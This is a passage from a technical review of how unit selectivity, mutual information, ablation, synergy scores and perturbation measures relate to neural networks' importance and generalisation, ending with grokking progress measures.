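A unit's mutual information with the class label measures how well someone could guess the label from that unit's activity. Ablating the unit, usually by fixing its activation at zero, shows how much worse the network performs without it. Several groups have applied both methods to the same image classifiers, and more recently to language models.

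### Two scores for one unit

Class selectivity measures how strongly a unit favours a single class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. For a ReLU unit, the score runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

The other score is the unit's mutual information with the label, I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y), where T is now one unit's binned activation.

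Both scores measure how a unit responds to inputs, but they can rank units in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and every unit is either on or off. A unit that is on only for cats has a selectivity of 1, but it carries 0.47 bits about the label because it is usually off. A unit that is on for five of the ten classes has a selectivity of 0.38, but it carries 1 bit.

### Reliance on single directions

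In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. They use "direction" to mean one unit's activation or a weighted combination of several units' activations. They reasoned that memorising examples takes more of a network's capacity than learning a pattern, so damage in a random place is more likely to impair a network that has memorised.

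They tested three kinds of ReLU network: one with two hidden layers on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. A convolutional network applies each small filter at every position in an image, and they treated all the outputs of one filter as a single unit. They trained some networks on correct labels and others with different fractions of the labels shuffled. Marrow and colleagues did not make this comparison for effective information (EI).

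They then ablated more and more units in random order and measured training accuracy rather than test accuracy, because a network trained on random labels performs at chance on new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer ablations, although those with a larger fraction of shuffled labels didn't always lose it sooner. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also added random noise to every unit, scaled to how much that unit normally varies, and the networks trained on shuffled labels again lost more accuracy.

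The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and training data, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. To give each network a single score, they used the area under the curve of accuracy against units ablated, so a larger area means less reliance on individual units. They reported these results:

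- In an MNIST network, the area began to shrink at the point in training when training loss and test loss began to diverge. EI stayed flat at that stage in the 2020 experiments.
- Over the training of a CIFAR-10 network, the area had a rank correlation of −0.73 with test loss.
- Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of training settings, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. When they used it to choose among 48 settings at a time, it picked one of the best five 83% of the time.

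This is much better evidence for a causal measure than anything the EI experiments produced. Ablation also avoids the rescaling problem, because removing a ReLU unit has the same effect however its weights are rescaled.

However, training can make a network robust to ablation without making it generalise. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. When Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout, even those trained on random labels lost little training accuracy until the fraction of units ablated exceeded the fraction dropped in training. Beyond that point, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels. A memorising network can become robust by storing the same information in several units, so a score based on light ablation could fail to distinguish it from one that generalises.

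### Selectivity was a poor guide to damage

Morcos and colleagues also ablated units one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in the MNIST network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less, and most of that correlation came from the early layers. Mutual information was little better at predicting the rise in loss, though it showed some relationship with it in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

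Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples, made CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation. It lowered their units' selectivity but raised the units' mutual information with the label. Low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that a unit carries little information about the classes.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing one unit can sharply lower accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365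 classes of equal size, a 50-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points.

Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class. Any unit looks important when judged by the worst-affected of 365 classes, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random combinations of units as a baseline. Removing these did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing individual units. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, using the unit's selectivity for each class. The classifier was right 38% of the time on networks it hadn't seen, far above chance.

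So an input-response score can predict the effect of an intervention if we measure the right effect. The bed unit's importance for test accuracy depends on how many bedrooms the test set contains, just as the cat and dog classifier's accuracy depended on the mix of animals.

### Ablating units in order of their information

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) tested mutual information most directly, in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. They scored every unit on held-out data, treating it as either on or off, and then ablated units in order of score. If a score reflects importance, removing the lowest-scoring units first should do less damage than removing units at random.

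Besides mutual information, they used a score they call Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which looks for the one class that changes a unit's behaviour most:

KL selectivity = max over y of D_KL[ P(T|Y=y) ‖ P(T) ]

This is 3.3 bits for the unit that is on only for cats and 1 bit for the unit that is on for half the classes.

Ranking all the units of a ReLU network together by mutual information failed to identify the most important ones. On MNIST, removing the lowest-scoring units first did more damage than removing units at random, and far more if the network had been trained with dropout. But within a single layer, units with high mutual information generally mattered more.

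This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Suppose two first-layer units score 0.1 and 0.2 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 10 points. Two second-layer units score 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the higher-scoring unit does more damage, but across all four units, removing the two with the highest scores does the least. In the real networks, first-layer units detected general features that carried little information about the class on their own, but everything later in the network depended on them. Second-layer units individually carried more information about the class, and many of them duplicated one another.

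The within-layer result didn't extend to sigmoid networks or to networks trained with batch normalisation, where Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship between the scores and the damage. Simpson's paradox can't explain everything in the earlier study, because Morcos and colleagues checked each layer separately and still found no positive relationship between selectivity and damage in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Those networks used batch normalisation, which may be the reason.

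Scoring units one at a time also misses duplication. Two identical units both get high scores even though the network needs only one of them. In the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the 100 highest-scoring units were enough for full accuracy, but destroying the network's ability to classify required removing about 250. Individual scores miss joint effects too, since two units that matter only in combination, as in XOR, both score zero.

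### Changing selectivity during training

Ablation tests what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to use. It can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

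A negative α lowers selectivity, and a positive α raises it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was still no worse than in ordinary networks, but reducing selectivity further lowered it. On CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and lost about two percentage points of accuracy when they cut it by a factor of 20. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried, and the strongest setting reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25%.

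The networks might still have been selective in combinations of units. But the most selective combination Leavitt and Morcos could find was also less selective than its counterpart in ordinary networks.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the extra term changes the weights in many ways, and changes other than the one in selectivity might explain part of the improvement. The experiments also provide little evidence about mutual information, since results with batch normalisation had already shown that selectivity can fall while mutual information rises. Low selectivity is not always better, either. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selective units matter for learning in the first epochs. It also describes follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturally occurring image distortions,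 and higher selectivity made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are image changes designed to cause mistakes. The best level of selectivity therefore depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

### How ablation can mislead

The most common problem is redundancy. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six units that a language model uses for the pattern of "an" before a vowel. After ablating most of the other units in the same layers, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of the six and used relative entropy to measure how far the model's predictions moved from normal. The relative entropy was 4.56 with none of the six, 0.68 with only the most important one and 0.06 with all of them. Yet some of the other five were enough to make up for the loss of the most important unit.

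When many units carry the same feature, removing one may have almost no effect. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating that unit changed a language model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But removing the direction shared by all the units that carry this distinction raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size.

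Ablating one component at a time can also miss joint effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studies ten attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. The model had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a key to" with the right name. Three heads seemed almost irrelevant when removed one at a time, but testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten heads showed that these three contributed substantially in pairs.

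Other parts of a network can compensate for damage too. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one of its two test conditions, language models used later layers to recover from damage to early ones. Compensation can also develop during training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to one layer, individual units in that layer became less important for particular classes, but units in the layer below became more important.

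Finally, ablation can replace a unit's activation with a value that the rest of the network never normally receives. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 5 and 6. Setting it to zero could do great damage even if the variation between 5 and 6 doesn't affect any answer. Setting it to its average, about 5.5, would remove only the variation. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own results from setting attention heads to zero.

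However, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage than setting it to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that a selective ReLU unit usually outputs zero, so its average may be a value it rarely takes. Amjad and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result in general, and found that the better choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of ablation.

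### Information that a model doesn't use

Recent studies of larger models also find that how much information activations carry doesn't always match how much they affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models trained to count objects. In the last layer, a simple classifier could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at those positions did change the answer, even though the classifier could recover little about the count from them.

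Some of the 324 attention heads in Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in cells, match known regulatory links between genes much better than others. But *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that destroying the attention patterns of the five or ten best-matching heads did not change how well the model predicted the effects of altering a gene.

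Evidence from ablation and mutual information sometimes agrees. *TELL-TALE* (2025) describes a method that chooses layers to remove from a language model for a particular task. Removing them raised both accuracy and the mutual information at the next layer. Since the choice of layers depends on the task, this doesn't show that mutual information could have identified them in advance.

### Ranking language-model components by synergy

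Two sources, X₁ and X₂, can provide information about Y in four ways:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Redundancy is the information that either source provides alone, unique information comes from only one source, and synergy is available only from both together. Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns (each source has its own unique term), so one of them needs a separate definition. A common choice is to define redundancy as the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, note that researchers have proposed several alternatives and that none is best for every purpose.

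The whole bit is synergy for XOR with two fair coins, and redundancy if both sources are copies of Y. AND has 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, and the difference is its φ_feedforward score from earlier, 0.189 bits. A layer could therefore score low because it had little synergy or because it had a lot of redundancy.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used this decomposition to rank the attention heads of Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models. In a DeepSeek model they ranked experts, which are sub-networks that the model switches between. The procedure was as follows:

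1. Have the model write 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in response to each prompt, and record the size of each head's output at each token.
2. For every pair of heads, calculate the synergy and redundancy that persist from one token to the next.
3. Average each head's results over all its pairs.
4. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, which has public training snapshots, this pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

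They then ablated components, starting with the most synergistic. This changed the predictions more than ablating in random order did in all four models they tested. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads. They also trained only half the heads of a small mathematical model. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training the redundant half or a random half, but with supervised training it made no significant difference which half they trained.

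These results show that a score from recorded activity can help locate components that matter, but they don't yet show that synergy is the reason. The ranking largely follows depth, so the test has the same weakness as ranking units across layers by mutual information. Removing the most synergistic heads concentrates the damage in the middle of the model, while random removal spreads it out. A better control would remove the same number of random heads from the same layers, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't describe one. They acknowledge that the size of a head's output is a crude substitute for its content. The scores also cover only pairs of heads, as Riedl and Rosas point out, so they miss any synergy that needs three or more.

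The ablations show that the model needs the heads in the synergistic core to solve the mathematical problems. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the core as a primary driver of generalisation, using mathematical reasoning as a proxy. The ablations can't support that conclusion, because a network that had memorised its answers would also fail without the units that stored them.

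## Do perturbation measures predict test accuracy across many networks?

Morcos and colleagues' ablation score ranked 192 networks almost in order of test accuracy, but all of them classified CIFAR-10 images, and a score that works on one collection of networks can fail on another. Researchers have since tested proposed predictors on thousands of networks at a time. Many of these predictors are perturbation measures, which measure how much disturbing a network's inputs, activations or weights changes its behaviour.

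### Comparing two rankings

To run such a test, researchers train many networks with different settings and check whether the score ranks them in the same order as their generalisation gaps. The usual statistic is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here are four made-up networks and two made-up scores, P and Q, where a higher score predicts a larger gap:

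| Network | Layers | Batches | Gap (points) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | small | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8 | large | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | small | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | large | 17 | 4 | 3 |

Four networks make six pairs. P ranks every pair correctly except B and C, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Q ranks A and B in the wrong order, as well as C and D, so its τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Q's modest score reflects only differences in the number of layers, and Q ranks networks of the same depth backwards.

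Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures and guarded against this by also comparing only networks that differ in a single setting. For each setting, they averaged τ over all such comparisons, then averaged the results across settings to get Ψ. In the example, P ranks both depth pairs (A with C, B with D) and both batch-size pairs (A with B, C with D) correctly, so its Ψ is 1. Q scores 1 for depth and −1 for batch size, so its Ψ is 0. Among their real networks, a score based on depth and otherwise random would have had a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

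Even a high Ψ doesn't show that the score explains the gap, because changing the batch size could affect the two separately. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test based on conditional mutual information. It measures how much the order of two networks' scores reveals about the order of their gaps when some of their settings are already known, and takes the lowest value over all choices of up to two known settings. The test uses mutual information to evaluate the scores, which can come from any measure.

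### Noise that fades from layer to layer

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, added random noise to one layer's input and tracked it through the rest of the network. The noise was 10% as large as the normal input. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it shrank rapidly relative to the activations as it passed through later layers.

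A layer can do this if it amplifies real activations more than it amplifies noise. Take a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs that multiplies by 10 in one direction and by 1 in the other 99. If the real activations lie in the amplified direction, they grow tenfold. Random noise is spread over all 100 directions, so most of it doesn't grow, and it falls from 10% of the signal to 1.4% of it. A layer that multiplied by 10 in every direction would leave the noise at 10%. The benefit depends on the data. If an unfamiliar input produced activations in one of the other 99 directions, the first layer would raise the noise from 10% of the signal to 14%.

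Arora and colleagues call the corresponding score the layer cushion:

μ = smallest value of ‖Ax‖ / (‖A‖·‖x‖) over the training examples

Here x is the layer's input, A is its weight matrix, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In the example, μ is 0.71 for the uneven layer and 0.1 for the even one. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same number doesn't change its cushion, so the score avoids the simplest form of the rescaling problem.

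The link to generalisation goes through compression. If later layers dampen noise, they will also dampen small errors in a layer's weights, so a shorter description of the weights will do. Arora and colleagues draw k random matrices of +1s and −1s before looking at the training data. For each one, they multiply its entries by the matching weights and add up the products. The k sums are enough to rebuild an approximate version of the layer, and the errors behave much like random noise. A network described by few numbers can't memorise many examples, which leads to a bound:

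test error of the compressed network ≤ training error + O(√(q·log r / m))

The compressed network has q adjustable numbers, each with r possible values, and m is the number of training examples. The training error here is the original network's, and it counts answers that are right by too small a margin as errors.

The later layers of the 19-layer network could be compressed heavily. One layer with 2.4 million weights had an effective count of about 23,000, or 1% of its actual number. But the sixth layer had an effective count of about 3.5 million, almost six times its actual number of weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the bound can't guarantee anything about the error rate. It was still many orders of magnitude smaller than the earlier bounds in the comparison.

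The bound at first covered only the compressed network, which is not the one used in practice. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended it to the original network.

Noise stability has been tested much less as a predictor. Arora and colleagues trained one network on correct labels and another of the same design on shuffled labels. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but the one trained on correct labels had larger cushions. In the 19-layer network, the test error kept falling after the training error was almost zero, and the bound also kept improving, though by less. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pair of networks and one training run. Jiang and colleagues also warn that shuffling labels changes the data set artificially, so a score that detects shuffling may not be able to rank networks trained on the same correct labels.

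### Sensitivity to the input

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, disturbed the input instead and looked only at the output. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, one for each combination of output and input:

J_ij = change in the probability of class i per unit change in pixel j

Its norm, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If ‖J‖ is 0.5, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel changes the class probabilities by about 0.005 in total. Novak and colleagues averaged the norm over test images, without using their labels.

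The norm varied greatly depending on where it was measured. In a network trained on MNIST, it was measured along an ellipse through the space of possible images that passed through three training images, and it dropped sharply near each one. Along ellipses placed at random, far from any real digit, it stayed about the same.

They then compared thousands of fully connected networks, almost all with perfect training accuracy. Networks trained on correct labels had lower norms than matching networks trained on random ones. Augmenting the training images, using ReLU units and training in small batches all reduced the generalisation gap, and networks trained in these ways also had lower norms. When they varied many settings at once, including width, depth and learning rate, the norm still correlated with the gap on all four image data sets. A second score, which counted how often units switched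 on or off as the image shifted sideways, failed this test because it mostly reflected how many units a network had.

For individual images the results were messier. Images with the very highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms far lower than those of correctly classified ones. The two-class case shows why. If p is the probability of one class and z is the total from which the network computes it, then

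dp/dx = p·(1 − p)·dz/dx

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network gives an answer a probability of 50% and about 0.001 when it gives 99.9%. A confidently wrong answer therefore has a small Jacobian. The average norm so partly measures confidence, which could explain some of its success. Novak and colleagues report that the Jacobian of the raw outputs, before conversion into probabilities, predicted test performance less well.

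*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended this work to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity predicted test loss even when measured before training. That would be useful for choosing a design without training every candidate. But an untrained network hasn't learned anything, so some of the correlation must come from the design rather than from training.

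Both measures tend to conflict with effective information (EI), which is high when a layer transmits uniform random noise. The layer that multiplies by 10 in every direction has a small cushion, but its EI would be higher than the uneven layer's if the bins fit its outputs. A layer can still have both a high EI and a large cushion, because EI uses large random settings over a unit's whole range, while a cushion concerns small disturbances of real activations. Such a layer could keep real inputs far apart and suppress the noise around each of them. But a training method that raised EI by making layers pass on everything would tend to reduce noise stability.

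### Forty measures on ten thousand networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three choices each. They repeated the experiment five times and also ran it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, which brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss, because otherwise some would have fitted the training set more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

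These are some of the results for the 2,187 networks:

| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (built from each layer's greatest amplification) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Variation between training updates at the end | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, in proportion to each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
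| True gap with a random error of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Classical theory suggests that the first two measures should rise with the gap, but both fell. The spectral bound did worst and was wrong on average for each of the seven settings.

The best measure perturbs weights instead of activations. It measures how far the weights can move in the most damaging direction before training error reaches 10%. Each weight's movement is limited in proportion to its size, so halving one weight and doubling the next no longer changes the result. This largely answers Dinh and colleagues' objection. The measure's Ψ was slightly higher than that of the true gap with a small random error added, and its τ means it ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly.

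The comparison covered measures based on weights, margins, sharpness and the course of training. It didn't include EI, information-plane scores, ablation, layer cushions or Novak's Jacobian norm, so we can't tell from it how they would have ranked.

### Judging a measure by its worst case

A measure that predicts well on average can still fail completely for particular changes of setting. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, took 24 measures from the same families and examined each change of setting separately, such as going from three layers to four with everything else fixed. They trained ten networks on each side of the change, compared all 100 pairs and recorded how often each measure ranked them wrongly. They excluded changes whose effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, which left only 328 of the 4,000 changes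 in width.

Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one change of setting. Most correctly predicted that more training data would reduce the generalisation gap, but some increased with more data in small, shallow networks. Changes in depth were harder to predict. One of the better measures, a version of sharpness based on random perturbations, did well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

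A measure fails this test if it does badly on just one change among thousands. That standard makes sense for a theory meant to explain generalisation, but it is too strict for someone who wants a rough guide to which network to use. Some measures did well on most of the changes, but the result makes it hard to trust any of them on a new kind of network without checking first.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a good predictor need not be a cause. If a classifier answers yes when w·x is positive, doubling w doubles its norm but changes none of the classifier's answers. Yet if the training method always picks the smallest w that separates the examples by a fixed margin, a small norm is a sign that the classifier will generalise. The norm reflects how the data and the training method interacted, and it stops being informative if it is changed after training. They conclude that insisting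 on causal measures could rule out some that work well in many situations.

### A competition to predict the gap

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest built on these ideas. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, meant to be higher for networks with larger gaps between training and test accuracy. They couldn't see the test images or the networks used for the final ranking. The organisers used two types of convolutional network and several data sets, including flowers, pets and clothing. Every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, or to a fixed loss, yet some pairs with the same architecture differed by up to 20 points in test accuracy.

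The contest ranked entries only by conditional mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1. High scores are hard to get on this scale. In the earlier study, the true gap with a random error of 5 points scored only 0.05, about the same as the best version of sharpness. According to a participant's forum post, *explain the baseline behavior*, the sharpness code that came with the practice networks scored 0.104 on the networks trained on SVHN but 0.005 on those trained on CIFAR-10. The approach that had led the earlier comparison was therefore almost uninformative on one of the two practice sets.

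*Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021) covers the three leading entries. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the winning method. The winners measured how tightly a hidden layer's activations cluster by class, relative to the distance between clusters, and combined this with the network's performance on blends of training images from the same class. The runner-up checked whether the network's answers stayed the same after changes to the training images such as flips and crops. The third-place team linked images with similar hidden activations and measured how often the linked images had different labels.

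None of the three estimated mutual information or set hidden units to chosen values. However, the winning cluster score is close to what Goldfeld and colleagues found that binned information scores measure. The contest result suggests that clustering is informative about generalisation, and that researchers can measure it directly without claiming to measure information in bits. The other successful component was perturbing the input, as in Novak's work, but with realistic changes to images instead of tiny random ones.

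### Reading the weights alone

Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney scored hundreds of published image and language models using only the models' weights in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks without access to training or testing data* (2021). They compared these scores with the accuracies reported by the models' developers.

For each layer's weight matrix W, Martin and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the factors by which the layer stretches its input in different directions. In well-trained networks, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, and the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls off roughly as λ^−α. Doubling λ makes eigenvalues four times rarer if α is 2 and sixteen times rarer if α is 4. A smaller α means a heavier tail, which they take as a sign that the layer has learned more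 structure from its data.

Simple measures of weight size tracked accuracy within families of well-trained models. Scores based on α were better at this and at distinguishing well-trained models from poorly trained ones. α has an advantage over measures of size because multiplying a whole layer by a constant scales all its eigenvalues by the same factor, which leaves α unchanged.

But models in one family often differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate, so a score can look good by tracking depth, as Q did. Martin and Mahoney found a version of this problem in networks from the 2020 competition. Measures of weight size did well across all depths together but could do badly among networks of the same depth. Measures of the spectrum's shape worked at a fixed depth but could fail when depths were mixed.

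Like EI, these scores can't distinguish a correct rule from its opposite, because reversing the sign of every weight in the last layer doesn't change any eigenvalue. Weight spectra are therefore best for comparing published models of similar design when the data are unavailable, because we can assume their developers trained them on sensible labels.

### Fragility and its limits

A later paper, *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025), reports that small changes to training can substantially alter many of the better-known measures while barely affecting the network's performance. The path norm was one of the better measures in the 2019 comparison, yet adjusting the learning rate or switching between similar training methods can reverse its trend as the training set grows.

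The paper scores measures by how much they vary under such changes. Tolerance of random pushes to the weights scored about 0.5, or about 0.25 when the pushes were in proportion to each weight. The correction that helped sharpness predict the gap therefore also makes this kind of measure steadier. A count of the weights scored exactly zero, because changing the learning rate doesn't change it. It was still a poor predictor, so stability is necessary but far from enough for a good measure.

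*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for networks large enough to memorise their data, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every data source and training method. The same network and training set are compatible with many different sets of correct labels for new inputs, as the random-label experiments showed.

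A measure can therefore work only if it relies on some property of the data. Novak and colleagues think the Jacobian norm works because small changes to a photograph rarely change what it shows, and they warn against assuming the same of a task like weather forecasting.

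## Do internal changes appear before a network begins to generalise?

The measures in the last section rank networks that have finished training. Predicting partway through training that a network is about to generalise is harder. Researchers mostly study this with grokking, because the network can take thousands of steps to generalise after fitting the training set, which leaves time to look for internal changes.

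### Addition on a circle

The standard task is addition modulo a prime, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by the prime. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used the prime 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for 40,000 epochs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Training included weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Without it, or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

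By studying the finished network's weights and activations, they worked out its algorithm. It treats numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers means adding two rotations:

1. Convert a and b into the sines and cosines of w·a and w·b, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the frequency.
2. Combine these, using trigonometric identities, into the sine and cosine of w(a + b).
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
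4. Add up the results for several frequencies and pick the c with the highest total.

The network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would leave too little margin between the correct answer and some wrong ones. At k = 14, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals 1.4 and the correct one totals 5.

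Nanda and colleagues checked this account by intervening on the hidden layer, where the five frequencies correspond to ten directions. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that random guessing would give.

### Restricted and excluded loss

These ablations led to two progress measures. Both are calculated from the network's output scores, written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies and a constant remain, so it is low if the trigonometric algorithm can do the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when only the five key frequencies are removed, so it is low if the network can still answer from memory.

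| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 (memorisation) | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 (circuit formation) | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 (cleanup) | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network shifted from memorised answers to the algorithm while its training and test losses barely changed. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the generalising circuit forms well before grokking, and that test performance jumps when weight decay removes the memorised solution.

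Both measures are interventional, because calculating them involves setting part of the computation to zero and recording the change in loss. But the intervention comes at the last step, after the hidden layers have finished, so both could be calculated from a table of the network's output scores for all 12,769 pairs alone. Ablating the ten hidden directions gives stronger causal evidence, but only about the network at the end of training.

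A circuit can also exist without the network generalising. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which is slower to learn but produces stronger outputs from weights of the same size. Memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, so there should be a critical size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. They predicted from this, and then observed, that some networks would fall from perfect to low test accuracy and others would generalise late and only partly. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) examines transformers that have to combine two facts, for example to name the birthplace of a book's author. Networks followed the same path whether or not they had grokked, identifying the linking item (here, the author) in their middle layers.

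### Synergy and redundancy during training

Kenzo Clauw, Sebastiano Stramaglia and Daniele Marinazzo wanted a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, they used the O-information, which extends mutual information to groups of units. For n units Z₁ to Zₙ, known together as Z:

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σ [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)]

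Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. If three units all copy one fair coin, any one, two or three of them have 1 bit of entropy, so Ω = 1 + 3·(1 − 1) = 1. If two units are independent fair coins and the third is their XOR, each unit has 1 bit of entropy, while any pair has 2 bits, as do all three together, so Ω = 2 + 3·(1 − 2) = −1.

A layer with one synergistic group and one redundant group would score zero, so a single score for the whole layer could miss both. They therefore sorted the 250 hidden units of a small ReLU network into 10 clusters of similar units and computed Ω for every combination of clusters. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

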